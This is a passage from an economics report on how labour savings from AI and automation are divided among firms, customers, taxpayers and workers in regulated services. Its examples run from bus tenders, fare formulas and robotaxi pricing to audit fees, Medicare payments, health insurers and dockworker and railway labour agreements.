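Actual bids suggest that a cost advantage of 17.5% would be very hard to match. TfL's *Bus tender results* (2016) lists individual bids for route 48 of between £4.71 million and £4.94 million a year, a gap of 5%. For route 188, TfL's *Bus tender results* (2005) shows a gap of 13%. Both winners undercut the lowest individual bid by about 4% with bids that covered several routes. Two tenders don't describe the whole market, but they show how a firm with a large technical lead could win a contract while passing on only a fraction of its saving.

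An authority can increase its share of the savings by buying the automated system itself and making it available to every bidder. The bidders would then compete on the remaining costs. But if the system has only one supplier, that supplier, rather than the operator, could take more of the savings by raising its charge from £2.5 million towards the £6 million that the system saves.

Transition costs also affect when the saving appears. Suppose conversion costs the operator £8 million. With four years left on the contract, the saving is worth £12.4 million to the operator, so it converts. With two years left, the saving is worth only £6.5 million, so the operator waits for the next contract. If a clause gave the authority half the saving during the contract, the operator's half over four years would be worth £6.2 million, and it would not convert unless the authority also paid part of the conversion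 cost.

### Fare formulas in Hong Kong and Singapore

Bidding determines what an authority pays, but passengers pay what the fare rules require. The formulas for changing fares in Hong Kong and Singapore include a deduction for productivity.

Hong Kong's main railway operator, MTR, uses this formula:

fare change = 0.5 × change in consumer prices + 0.5 × change in transport wages − productivity factor

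The Legislative Council's *MTR Fare Adjustment for 2025 and Adjustment of Airport Express Fares* (2025) reported that prices had risen by 1.4% and transport wages by 3.1%, and that the productivity factor was 0.8%. The fare formula therefore gave 1.45%. MTR carries forward any result within 1.5% of zero instead of applying it, so fares stayed the same. TVB News' *MTR fares to be frozen as adjustment formula falls short of trigger* (2026) reported that the 2026 calculation gave 1.4%, and MTR froze fares again.

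Since a review in 2023, the productivity factor has depended on MTR's profit from property development in Hong Kong, not on the productivity of the railway. The factor could rise if MTR sold more flats, which would reduce what passengers pay, but it would not change if MTR saved money by automating trains or maintenance.

Hong Kong has a similar formula for franchised bus fares, but the government treats the result as only one of several factors. The Legislative Council's *Fare Increase Applications from Franchised Bus Operators* (2024) puts the productivity deduction at 0.3% a year, which is intended to represent half of operators' productivity gains. Legislative Council papers show that the deduction was also 0.3% in 2006.

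Bus operators must also share high profits with passengers by setting aside half of any return above 8.7% on their fixed assets for fare discounts or to reduce later fare increases. Suppose a company with HK$5 billion of fixed assets earns HK$100 million a year, a return of 2%. If automation adds HK$300 million a year, the return reaches 8% and passengers receive nothing under this rule. If it adds HK$500 million, they receive HK$82.5 million, or 16.5% of the saving. Hong Kong's largest bus company, KMB, has lately earned too little for the rule to apply. Its parent's *Annual Report 2024* records no money set aside for passengers in 2023 or 2024.

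With profits this low, a labour saving would probably reduce the next fare increase rather than cut fares. In 2026, KMB asked for a 16% increase and Citybus for 17.7% (星島頭條, *巴士加價｜專營巴士齊申加價 幅度曝光！九巴申請16%、城巴17.7%、嶼巴9.8%*, 2026). On 8 December the government approved 7.3% for KMB and 9% for Citybus, citing expensive diesel, weak passenger numbers and the need to pay staff competitively (*三專營巴士營辦商加價申請獲批*, 2026). It kept the fare arrangement but updated the productivity deduction, so the 0.3% may no longer apply.

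Singapore's formula for 2023 to 2027 appears in the Public Transport Council's *Fare Adjustment Formula and Mechanism Review Report 2023* (2023):

fare change = 0.5 × change in core consumer prices + 0.4 × change in wages + 0.1 × change in energy prices − 0.1% + 1.1%

The 1.1% pays for extra capacity, such as new railway lines. The 0.1% deduction is for productivity. It used to be half of operators' actual productivity gains, measured as value added per employee, but productivity excluding government support fell during the pandemic. The council then switched to a fixed deduction so that operators would still have a target.

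Neither version would handle automation well. A hypothetical Singapore operator has 1,000 employees, S$200 million of revenue and S$100 million of value added. AI replaces 300 employees who cost S$60,000 each, and the supplier charges S$10 million a year, so the net saving is S$8 million. Value added falls to S$90 million because of the supplier's charge, but value added per employee rises by 29%. If the operator made this change over five years and the old rule took half the yearly gain, fares would end up about 12% lower, which would cost the operator S$25 million a year, three times the saving. The fixed deduction would return only about S$1 million.

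The same arithmetic applies to the £20 million bus network. The table assumes that fares cover the network's whole cost. It counts the entire deduction as a share of the AI saving, which overstates that share because the deduction also covers ordinary improvements.

| Formula | Yearly deduction | Fare reduction after five years | Share of the £3.5 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, 2026 | 0.8% | £790,000 | 23% |
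| Hong Kong buses, 2024 | 0.3% | £300,000 | 9% |
| Singapore, 2023 to 2027 | 0.1% | £100,000 | 3% |

In Singapore, the loss from lower fares also falls on different parties depending on the contract. The government keeps the bus fares and pays operators a fee, so the fare formula divides bus costs between passengers and taxpayers. The government gains from an operator's savings when it awards the next contract, and passengers benefit only if the government or the council then lowers fares.

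Savings from automation could easily go towards government subsidies before they lower fares, so taxpayers may benefit before passengers do. *Bus, train fares to rise by up to 13 cents for adults* (Hamzah, 2026) reported that the 2026 formula gave a fare increase of 5.3%, to which the council added 1.7 percentage points carried over from earlier years. A further 7.7% has yet to be applied. The government covers the gap in the meantime, and the Ministry of Transport's *Long term sustainability of annual public transport subsidies* put the extra subsidy at $200 million after the previous year's review.

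### What happens if automation lowers pay?

A wage index measures pay rates, not the number of employees. If an operator removes half its drivers and pays the rest the same, its wage bill falls sharply but the index doesn't change. If automation also weakens drivers' bargaining position and slows their pay growth, the effect on fares depends on whose wages the index includes.

Hong Kong's fare formulas use wages in the transport sector. If those wages grow by 1% a year instead of 3%, MTR's formula lowers the annual fare change by one percentage point. After five years, fares are about 5% lower than they would have been. Part of the passengers' gain comes from workers' pay, including pay at firms that have not automated.

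This can also favour an operator that has not automated. On the £20 million network, the lower index would cut fare income by about £1 million a year after five years. If the network had not automated and still had a payroll of £12.5 million, the slower pay growth would save it about £1.2 million, leaving it slightly better off. If it had automated and had a payroll of £6.5 million, it would save only £600,000, so £400,000 of its automation saving would go to passengers.

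Singapore adjusts fares using an index of average earnings across the whole country. Its public transport system employs about 22,000 people, too few for a fall in their pay to affect the index much, so lower pay would not reduce fares automatically. The council chose a general index because using operators' actual labour costs would give them less reason to control those costs.

A national index can push fares up to cover wages that operators no longer pay. Suppose wages rise by 4% a year and other prices by 2%. If automation halves labour's share of costs, the weight on wages should fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the weight on prices should rise by 0.2. Keeping the old weights would make fares rise by an extra 0.4 percentage points a year, four times the productivity deduction. Reviewing the weights soon after a large automation programme would therefore help passengers more than a modest increase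 in the deduction.

### Driverless buses and trains in 2026

The bus network in the example is still hypothetical. Stagecoach ran automated buses across the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland from 2023 to early 2025, but each carried a safety driver and a second employee to help passengers, so the service used more labour than an ordinary bus. The company ended it because too few people used it. In Singapore, a small shuttle at the Sentosa resort began running without a safety operator in 2025, but a short resort loop is much easier to automate than a city route.

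Published costs are scarce, so the £2.5 million in the example is an assumption. It works out at about £7.60 a bus hour, and the saving would disappear if that rose to £18. Robotaxis may bring down the price of sensors and software, but buses would still need their own safety approval and someone to help passengers who can't board alone.

Driverless trains are far more established than driverless buses. Vancouver has run them since the 1980s, and Paris has converted two of its busiest metro lines. The trains run on separate tracks, where a computer has much less to deal with than on a street. A new line can include the necessary signalling and platform doors, but converting an old one is expensive.

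A Transport for London analysis that became public in 2020 put the cost of driverless trains on the Underground at about £7 billion. At 5% interest, financing that sum would cost £350 million a year, which is more than the £340 million a year saved by removing 4,000 drivers who each cost £85,000. The case improves if the old trains and signals need replacing anyway, because then only the extra cost of making them driverless counts against the saving.

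A driverless train may still have a member of staff on board, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, and union agreements can require one. If an authority pays to convert a line to driverless trains and still keeps a person on each one, the service may become more frequent or reliable, but there will be little labour saving to share.

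## Taxis, auditors and doctors

A transport authority can recover savings on labour by inviting new bids for a bus contract, but nobody collects bids on behalf of taxi passengers or patients. In these trades the state limits who may do the work or, as with American Medicare, sets the fee. Whoever holds the licence or sends the bill keeps any saving until competition, bargaining or a fee cut reduces what they can charge.

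### What a taxi licence is worth

In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 taxi licences and no idle taxis, lower costs left the fare unchanged. Suppose each taxi there earns £10,000 a year more than it needs to cover the driver, the car and an ordinary return on the money invested. If investors want 8% a year, they will pay £125,000 for a licence, because

licence value = yearly rent / required return

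Automation then saves each taxi a net £6,000 a year, which raises the yearly rent to £16,000 and the value of the licence to £200,000. The £75,000 gain goes to whoever owns the licence when investors learn of the saving, and anyone who buys it afterwards earns only the ordinary 8% return.

This makes the saving hard to recover later. If the city cuts fares enough to give passengers the £6,000, a recent buyer loses £75,000 without having made the gain. The city could avoid the problem by auctioning one-year licences. Bidders would then pay up to £16,000 instead of £10,000, and taxpayers would receive the saving.

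New York's taxi licences, called medallions, sold for more than $1 million in 2014, and many owners were drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy them. Uber and Lyft drivers didn't need one, and within a few years medallions were selling for less than $200,000. An automated taxi could therefore raise or destroy the value of existing medallions, depending on whether the city requires it to have one.

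### Robotaxi fares in San Francisco

California requires driverless taxi companies to hold state permits, but it doesn't cap the number of vehicles the way New York caps taxi medallions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, sets its own fares in San Francisco and competes with human drivers on Uber and Lyft.

The best fare comparison comes from Obi, whose app compares ride prices. Obi simulated 94,348 ride requests across the San Francisco Bay Area between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*, which also gives the average waits. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* reports average fares from that survey and an earlier one in April 2025. The last column of the table adds the cost of waiting, assuming a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour.

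| Service | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025-26 | Average wait in winter | Winter fare plus waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes | $21.60 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes | $18.52 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes | $17.18 |
| Tesla | – | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes | $13.28 |

Waymo was the most expensive in both surveys, though its premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13%. With a 15% tip, an Uber ride would have cost about $20.09 in the winter, slightly more than a Waymo. Median fares, which a few expensive trips can't distort, were lower. TaxiPoint reports medians of $12.99 for Lyft and $7.39 for Tesla.

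Tesla's cars still carried a human safety driver (Obi, 2026), so their low fares are not evidence of a labour saving. Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

Tesla entered the market between the two surveys, so comparing them gives a rough view of how a new rival affects fares. Waymo's average fare fell by 74 cents, or 3.6%, while Uber's rose by $1.89 and Lyft's by $1.03, so most of the narrowing in the gap between Waymo and Uber came from Uber's increase. This is weak evidence about competition because Tesla had only about 100 to 170 cars, the second survey covered the holiday season, and neither survey included a similar city that Tesla had not entered.

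### Why does a driverless ride cost more?

One likely reason is that Waymo has too few cars for everyone who wants one, and a high fare keeps waits short. In June 2026 the company began selling a membership that offers priority pickups and returns 10% of fares as credit (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) gives the price. At the winter's average fare, the credit alone covers the monthly charge after 16 rides, so for frequent passengers the membership is partly a discount. But priority pickups are worth paying for only if there are sometimes too few cars.

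Passengers may also prefer the service. Some like having the car to themselves and would pay more for it even if Waymos were plentiful. The survey collected price quotes but didn't record which rides people chose, so it can't measure this preference.

Market power could explain the rest of the premium. The only company offering driverless rides can charge a markup to people who want one. If the premium is due to scarcity, it should shrink as Waymo adds cars, even without a driverless rival. If it is due to market power, it should shrink when a comparable rival arrives, even if the total number of cars stays the same. A premium due to quality should survive both changes. Tesla's supervised cars were too few and too different to serve as that rival. Amazon's Zoox, which has no driver, would be a better test, but its fares could also exceed Uber's, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips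 The Human Driver* (2026).

These fares don't give a pass-through rate, because Waymo's cost per ride, including the car, the sensors and remote support, isn't public. There may not yet be a net saving to share. Human drivers can be worse off even without one. Those in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

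### An auditor's own audit bill

A taxi passenger who dislikes the fare can take a bus, but a public company has to buy an audit every year, and only registered firms may sell it one. Most large companies choose among the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and independence rules can exclude a firm that does other work for them. Changing auditor takes up managers' time and may worry investors. Companies also can't easily judge the quality of an audit, so they may take a low price as a sign of poor work.

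As in a bus tender, how much of the saving the company can get depends on the next-best bidder. If AI saves every large audit firm £100,000 on a job but none of them offers to do it for less, the company has no cheaper offer to use in negotiating with its auditor.

A determined client can still get a lower fee, as KPMG did. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the firm told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on what it saved by using AI. The audit was of KPMG International, which coordinates the national KPMG firms. Its finance chief negotiated a 14% cut, according to The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees*. Balakrishnan (2026) adds that regulatory filings confirm the fee fell from 2024 to 2025, and quotes Grant Thornton's reply that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment".

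Calculating a pass-through rate requires the fall in cost as well as the 14% fall in price. If staff time accounts for 70% of the fee and AI reduced hours by 20%, a 14% price cut would pass on the whole saving. If AI reduced hours by 40%, the same cut would pass on only half. Neither firm has published the hours, and the fee might have fallen for other reasons.

KPMG is also an unusual buyer because it sells audits itself, so it knows how long an audit takes and what the software can do. An ordinary manufacturer would have to take its auditor's word for both. Balakrishnan suggests that KPMG's and Grant Thornton's clients may now look harder at their own bills, and KPMG would find it awkward to tell them that AI saves nothing.

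A cheaper audit could also be a worse one. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found in 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality. Without that measurement, a client can't tell how much of a fee cut comes from real savings and how much from a less thorough audit.

### Lawyers and the billable hour

Many lawyers charge by the hour, so when a job takes less time, the client's bill should fall automatically. A job that takes ten hours at £300 an hour costs the client £3,000. If AI cuts it to six hours, the bill falls to £1,800. To get back to £3,000, the firm would have to raise its rate to £500 an hour or switch to a fixed fee.

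In 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, and that keeping a flat fee unchanged may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. The advice does not stop firms from raising their hourly rates, as the largest American firms seem to have done in 2025, though AI may not have been the reason.

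Large companies buy legal work repeatedly and can compare bills, but most households can't. When the CMA studied legal services in England and Wales in 2016, only about a fifth of individual customers had compared providers before choosing one, and few firms published their prices. Solicitors have since had to publish prices for some common services, including house purchases and probate. The CMA's evidence predates generative AI, so it doesn't cover savings from AI, but it suggests that lawyers who serve households are under little pressure to pass those savings on quickly.

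### How Medicare prices a doctor's time

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, doesn't negotiate with each doctor. Its fee schedule gives every service a number of relative value units for the doctor's work, the expenses of the practice and malpractice insurance, as CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains. CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme. Leaving out an adjustment for local costs,

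fee = (work units + practice units + malpractice units) × conversion factor

The work units depend on how long the service takes and how demanding it is. The conversion factor, which turns units into dollars, was $33.40 for most doctors in 2026, so a procedure with 10 work units, 8 practice units and 1 malpractice unit paid about $635. If AI helps the doctor finish it faster, the fee stays at $635 until CMS changes the units, and the practice keeps the saving.

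For 2026, CMS introduced an "efficiency adjustment" to recover some savings of this kind. *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (Franco and Crossan, 2025) describes a 2.5% cut in the work units and assumed time for about 7,700 services. CMS reasoned that procedures, scans and diagnostic tests take less effort as doctors gain experience and technology improves. It exempted services it values by time, such as office visits and psychotherapy, along with maternity care and services new in 2026.

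CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, which measures the cost of running a practice. That adjustment reflects productivity in the wider economy, so the method resembles Ofgem's efficiency target for gas networks. The CMS version is much milder, at about 0.5% a year, and applies only to the work units. Newer data would have given 3.6%, but CMS chose to start with the lower figure. The next recalculation is due in 2029.

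In the example, the adjustment removes 0.25 work units, worth $8.35, from the total of 10. If AI let the doctor do the work in 20% less time with the same effort per minute, the adjustment would recover only about an eighth of the value of the time saved.

Taxpayers don't keep even that eighth, because changes in relative values must by law leave Medicare's total spending about the same. When CMS cuts the units for some services, it raises the conversion factor for all services. In 2026 it raised the factor by 0.49% for this purpose. If the efficiency adjustment caused all of that increase, the procedure's net fee fell by about 0.8% and the fee for an ordinary office visit rose by 0.49%. The adjustment mostly moved money from surgeons and radiologists to doctors who spend their time talking to patients.

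### Have operations become quicker?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, objects that the cut is based on an assumption rather than on data about doctors' work. The AMA's *CMS should revise pay proposals to strengthen private practice* cites a study of 1.7 million operations in 11 surgical specialties, which found that operating times rose by 3.1% between 2019 and 2023 and that 90% of the 249 types of procedure took as long as before or longer. The American College of Surgeons' *Evidence Fails to Support Proposed CMS “Efficiency Adjustment” Payment Rule* (2025) adds that operations had become more complex.

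This is good evidence against applying a general productivity figure to surgery. It is much less informative about scans and laboratory tests, where software can do more of the work. The data also end before most hospitals had much generative AI. A stable operating time also doesn't prove that the fee was right to begin with. CMS has long relied on AMA surveys of how long services take and what they cost, and says the surveys have low response rates and their results often differ from measured data.

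The AMA accepts that the times should be accurate and that popular services need frequent review. It wants CMS to review them using data and doctors' advice. That method would be better for AI, since faster scan reading is no evidence that hip replacements take less time. But it would be slower and leave doctors' organisations with more influence over the result.

### The 2027 fees

*New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the final rule for 2027, published on 4 November 2026, lowers the conversion factor for most doctors by 2.31%, from $33.40 to $32.63. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the cut to the end of a one-year 2.5% increase from Congress, a cause unrelated to efficiency. Congress could still vote more money.

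Slow fee growth probably recovers more for taxpayers than the efficiency adjustment does. The law raises the conversion factor by 0.25% a year for most doctors, while CMS projected that practice costs would rise by 2.5% in 2027, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). At that rate, fees fall by about 2.2% a year relative to costs unless Congress intervenes. Doctors generally can't charge Medicare patients more to make up the difference. A practice that saves 2% a year with AI would therefore lose the whole saving, and one that saves nothing would face the same relative fall in fees. The AMA cites a warning from Medicare's trustees that patients could eventually struggle to find a doctor who accepts the programme.

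The 2027 rule also contains a more targeted deduction. When a doctor performs a minor procedure and an office visit on the same day, CMS will cut the cheaper fee by 20% because some of the work overlaps. The agency had proposed 50%. The AMA opposed the cut, arguing that the procedure fees already excluded the overlap.

The fee schedule can be slow to reflect a cheaper technology. In July 2026, CMS proposed lowering fees for remote monitoring because the devices may cost less than it had estimated, but a rule limits the yearly cut for an existing service to 19%. A $50 fee that should be $25 would fall to $40.50, $32.81 and $26.57 before reaching $25 in the fourth year. An AI supplier whose product has its own billing code would benefit from the same limit.

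### When AI notes raise the bill

AI note-taking software listens to a consultation and drafts the record. It saves doctors time on the services that CMS exempted from the efficiency adjustment, and it can increase what they charge. Doctors usually bill an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, and a fuller note can support a higher level.

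A common mid-level visit carries 1.30 work units and the next level up carries 1.92. At the 2027 conversion factor, the difference is worth $20.23, before any extra payment for practice expenses. Suppose the software saves $5 of the doctor's time per visit, net of its price, and moves one visit in twenty up a level. The average bill then rises by $1.01. The pass-through rate is about −0.2, which is negative because the price of a visit rises while its cost falls.

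Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted the software billed about 1.8 more relative value units a week than they otherwise would have, worth roughly $3,000 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw about 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase came from providing more care rather than charging more for the same visit. The doctors chose whether to use the software, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison didn't account for.

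Higher billing per visit is not necessarily improper. Doctors who write notes late in the evening may leave out problems they treated, and the software would correct the omission. The software may also record minor problems that had no effect on the patient's care. The insurer's bill goes up in both cases, and an auditor couldn't tell them apart from billing data alone, but would have to compare recordings of visits with the notes and charges.

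### What health insurers may keep

Private insurers can also use AI to process claims and answer calls. American law requires them to spend at least 80% of premiums, after certain taxes and fees, on medical care and improving its quality. For large employers' policies, the minimum is 85%. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference.

The rule limits administration and profit together, so it doesn't require an insurer to pass on administrative savings. The table shows an insurer that starts at the 80% minimum and keeps its premiums unchanged. The table leaves out the rule's three-year averaging.

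| $ million a year | Before AI | AI cuts administration | AI cuts medical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Medical claims | 800 | 800 | 780 |
| Administration | 150 | 120 | 150 |
| Refund to customers | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Profit before tax** | **50** | **80** | **50** |

The insurer keeps the whole $30 million saved on administration, unless competitors or state regulators who review premiums force it to charge less. It keeps none of the $20 million cut in claims, for example from catching duplicate bills, and is worse off once it lowers premiums to match. The most it can then charge is $780 million / 0.8, or $975 million, which leaves $195 million for administration and profit instead of $200 million.

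When claims rise, by contrast, an insurer spending only the required minimum share of premiums on claims can collect another 25 cents for itself for each extra $1 of medical spending, provided customers will pay the higher premium. Cicala, Lieber and Marone found signs of this in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019). After the rule took effect, insurers that had been below the minimum for individual policies met it by spending about 7% more on claims, and premiums did not fall. Such insurers have less reason to challenge the higher bills that result from AI-written notes.

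The rule doesn't cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only for the paperwork. Most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans. These employers can renegotiate the insurer's administration fee, and they bear any increase in claims directly. A large employer could therefore press its insurer for a lower fee, as KPMG did with its auditor, and would have good reason to check the doctors' bills as well.

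## What workers gain and lose

When a health insurer automates its claims desk or a bus operator automates its buses, it saves on wages. Earlier sections covered the savings that go to customers, taxpayers and owners. Workers who keep their jobs may also receive part of the savings through higher pay. The losses to those who lose their jobs are counted separately from the savings.

### Who gets a raise when a firm does well?

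Rent-sharing occurs when a firm that earns more than it needs to stay in business passes some of the extra to its staff. It is hard to measure because good staff can also command higher pay and make a firm more profitable. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Kline, Petkova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing American firms whose first patent applications were initially allowed with those whose applications were initially rejected. The two groups had looked alike until the patent office's decisions.

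For the patents that seemed most valuable in advance, initial approval raised the firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

Employees who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application did much better, earning about $7,800 more a year, or 61 cents for each dollar of surplus per worker. Excluding the inventors, the figure was 48 cents. Most of the gain went to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Company officers did especially well, and men gained more than women. New recruits started on the same pay as before. Kline and colleagues think firms were paying to keep people who are expensive to replace, and estimate that replacing one costs about as much as a new recruit earns in a year.

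The bus operator in the first section had £6 an hour left after cutting its price. A 30% share would give its staff £1.80 of that, close to the £2 assumed there for engineers and controllers. But that share may not apply here, because half the firms in the patent study had 17 workers or fewer, and valuable patents led them to hire, whereas AI saves money by reducing the number of people needed. Software that records what experienced staff know could also make those staff cheaper to replace.

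Direct evidence on AI points to a lower share of the gains going to workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI chatbots. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain reached their pay. An analyst could reasonably use a share of 30% for the few engineers who keep an automated system running and near zero for everyone else.

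### Why regulated firms often paid well

A firm that faces no cheaper rival can pay high wages without losing customers, and if its regulator lets it recover the cost, it has little reason to resist a union. American road haulage is the classic case. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, usually refused to license new hauliers that would harm existing ones, and it let hauliers set their rates together. Rose (1988) explains in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* that this kept rates above competitive levels and created rents for owners and drivers to divide.

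*Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) found that when regulation limited competition in US trucking, union drivers earned 50% more than non-union drivers. They received more than two-thirds of the industry's rents, the extra income that came from those limits. After the Interstate Commerce Commission and Congress loosened the limits between 1978 and 1980, many non-union firms entered the industry and the union wage premium fell below 30%. Union members lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year.

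Much of what hauliers' customers gained may have come from lower pay for union drivers. After adjusting for differences between workers, union pay fell by 20% in real terms. Labour made up about 60% of operating costs, so a union haulier that cut its whole wage bill by 20% would lower its costs by 12%. Between 1978 and 1984, the real price per ton-mile for general services fell by 14% among the largest regulated hauliers. The comparison is rough because the wage bill covers more than drivers and other costs changed too, but lower pay could account for most of the fall in price without any improvement in how firms moved freight.

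When Congress loosened control of the railways in 1980, by contrast, few non-union rivals could challenge them. Railway workers' real hourly earnings rose by 20% between 1975 and 1985. The number of jobs at the large railways fell by 8% a year after 1980, mostly because the companies bought workers out with severance pay or early pensions. Limits on entry protected the pay of those who remained. AI weakens that protection because a monopoly can buy a substitute for its own staff even if no new competitor enters the market.

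Not every regulated trade shared its rents with workers. *Motor Bus Driver Earnings in Regulated and Deregulated Environments* (1994) found no evidence of rent sharing among American bus drivers from 1973 to 1990. Pay fell after deregulation, but it fell as much for non-union drivers as for union ones. An analyst therefore needs to compare local pay before assuming that a regulated firm's staff earn a rent.

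### When a saving is partly a transfer

Where workers do earn a rent, part of the labour saving is money they used to receive, and moving it to someone else does not make the economy as a whole richer. Suppose £4 of the £27.35 that a driver costs per bus hour is rent, so the driver's next-best work is worth £23.35. Then £4 of the operator's £12 net saving is a transfer from the driver to whoever receives the saving, and the other £8 is a gain in efficiency.

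Automation can save the operator money even when it wastes resources. If the whole automated system cost £24.35 an hour, the operator would save £3 an hour and buy it. But the economy would be using £24.35 of equipment and supervision to free a driver whose work elsewhere is worth £23.35. The £3 saving would be a £4 transfer from the driver minus £1 of waste, assuming the AI supplier charges no more than the system costs to provide. This can happen more often in trades with higher rents, so a large saving in a well-paid regulated service deserves closer scrutiny.

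### The dockworkers' price

Pacific coast dockworkers gave up work rules in exchange for an employer-paid fund. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machinery, stop handling the same cargo twice and send home men they didn't need. Employers paid $5 million a year into the fund for five and a half years, on top of the $1.5 million already in it. The fund guaranteed fully registered dockworkers a minimum weekly income if new methods reduced their hours, but not if trade declined. It also paid for benefits such as early pensions. If the fund ran short, the payments would shrink in proportion. Each day of a strike that broke the agreement could reduce the employers' contribution by up to $13,650.

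FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, puts the industry's saving at about $200 million over the life of the agreement. The $27.5 million that employers paid into the fund is about 14% of that. Dockworkers also won pay rises, so their full share was probably larger. The fund covered only people already on the full register, much as the gains from patents went to existing staff.

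The bargain benefited later generations of workers who became registered. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, full-time registered workers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, and employers have the right to introduce modern technology. The association negotiates against these workers, so it has a reason to publicize how well they are paid.

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts chose a levy on cargo. Since 1960, shipping lines have paid a "container royalty" on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. The *Master Contract* between the employers' alliance (USMX) and the International Longshoremen's Association sets the current rates for ships that carry only containers.

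| Levy | $ per ton | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First and third royalties | 2.00 | Cash on top of wages |
| Second and fourth royalties | 2.50 | Health care |
| Fifth royalty fund | 0.85 | Shortfalls in local health, holiday and vacation funds |
| Container freight stations | 0.25 | Subsidies for packing stations, and training |
| **Total** | **5.60** | |

A container with ten tons of cargo therefore brings in $56. The levy rises with trade, however many dockworkers there are, so fewer people can end up sharing more money. It isn't adjusted for inflation, and the first royalty is still $1, as it was in 1960, when a dollar bought about eleven times as much. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers used to keep half of the money above a tonnage limit, until the latest deal ended this. At busy ports, the change could be worth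 tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker.

That deal runs until September 2030 and restricts automation much more directly:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals, use container equipment "devoid of human interaction", or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely.
- They may not use automation or AI for clerical work.
- Other new technology requires an agreement on staffing, or a ruling from an arbitrator if talks fail. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund.
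- New yard cranes may run by remote control, but each needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at once.

The top basic wage rises from $39 an hour to $63. The wage deal will add $4.95 billion to labour costs by 2030 if hours keep growing as they have since 2013, according to a *Journal of Commerce* estimate carried by S&P Global. The starting rate for new recruits is $27 an hour, rising to $30 from October 2026, and they need four qualifying years to reach the top rate.

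Unlike a royalty, which shares the savings from automation, a ban prevents them. If software could do half the clerks' work at these ports, the clerks would keep their jobs, but neither customers nor dockworkers would otherwise benefit before October 2030. Few workers in regulated services could win such terms. Dockworkers can close a coast's ports within hours, whereas the planners at a gas network could stop work for a week before most households noticed.

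### Driver-only trains

British train drivers have similar power. In July 1982, an MP complained in the House of Commons that British Rail had spent £150 million of public money electrifying the line from Bedford to London St Pancras, but the new trains stood idle because the unions had not agreed how to staff them (Hansard, 1982). At 5% interest, leaving £150 million idle would cost £7.5 million a year. Driver-only trains, which had no guard, started running in March 1983. British Rail had withheld wages to force the drivers' union, ASLEF, to agree, according to a catalogue entry for a news broadcast (Learning on Screen, *One-man trains introduced on Bedpan line*, 1983).

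Southern, a commuter railway south of London, paid its drivers to accept a new working method. Rail Technology Magazine's *ASLEF members agree on deal to end long running Southern dispute* (2017) reports that drivers won a 28.5% pay rise over five years, after a dispute that began in April 2016. The company also promised a second safety-trained person on every train covered by the deal, except in exceptional circumstances. According to RAIL, a trade magazine, the rise replaced the ordinary settlements for 2016 to 2020, so only part of it was payment for accepting the new method. If drivers would have received 3% a year anyway, the deal left their pay about 11% higher than it would have been.

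Because the second person stayed, the railway could save little on labour. It gained the right to run a train when that person was missing, which helps passengers but does little to reduce the wage bill. The saving from an automated train therefore depends on the staffing agreement as well as the number of jobs and the wage.

### Telephone operators

Workers without that bargaining power have to find something else to do. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the regulated company that dominated American telephone service, replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the national network. The switches reached different cities in different years, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women in cities that had them with those in cities that did not. A summary of the research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, reports a permanent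 fall of 50% to 80% in the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators.

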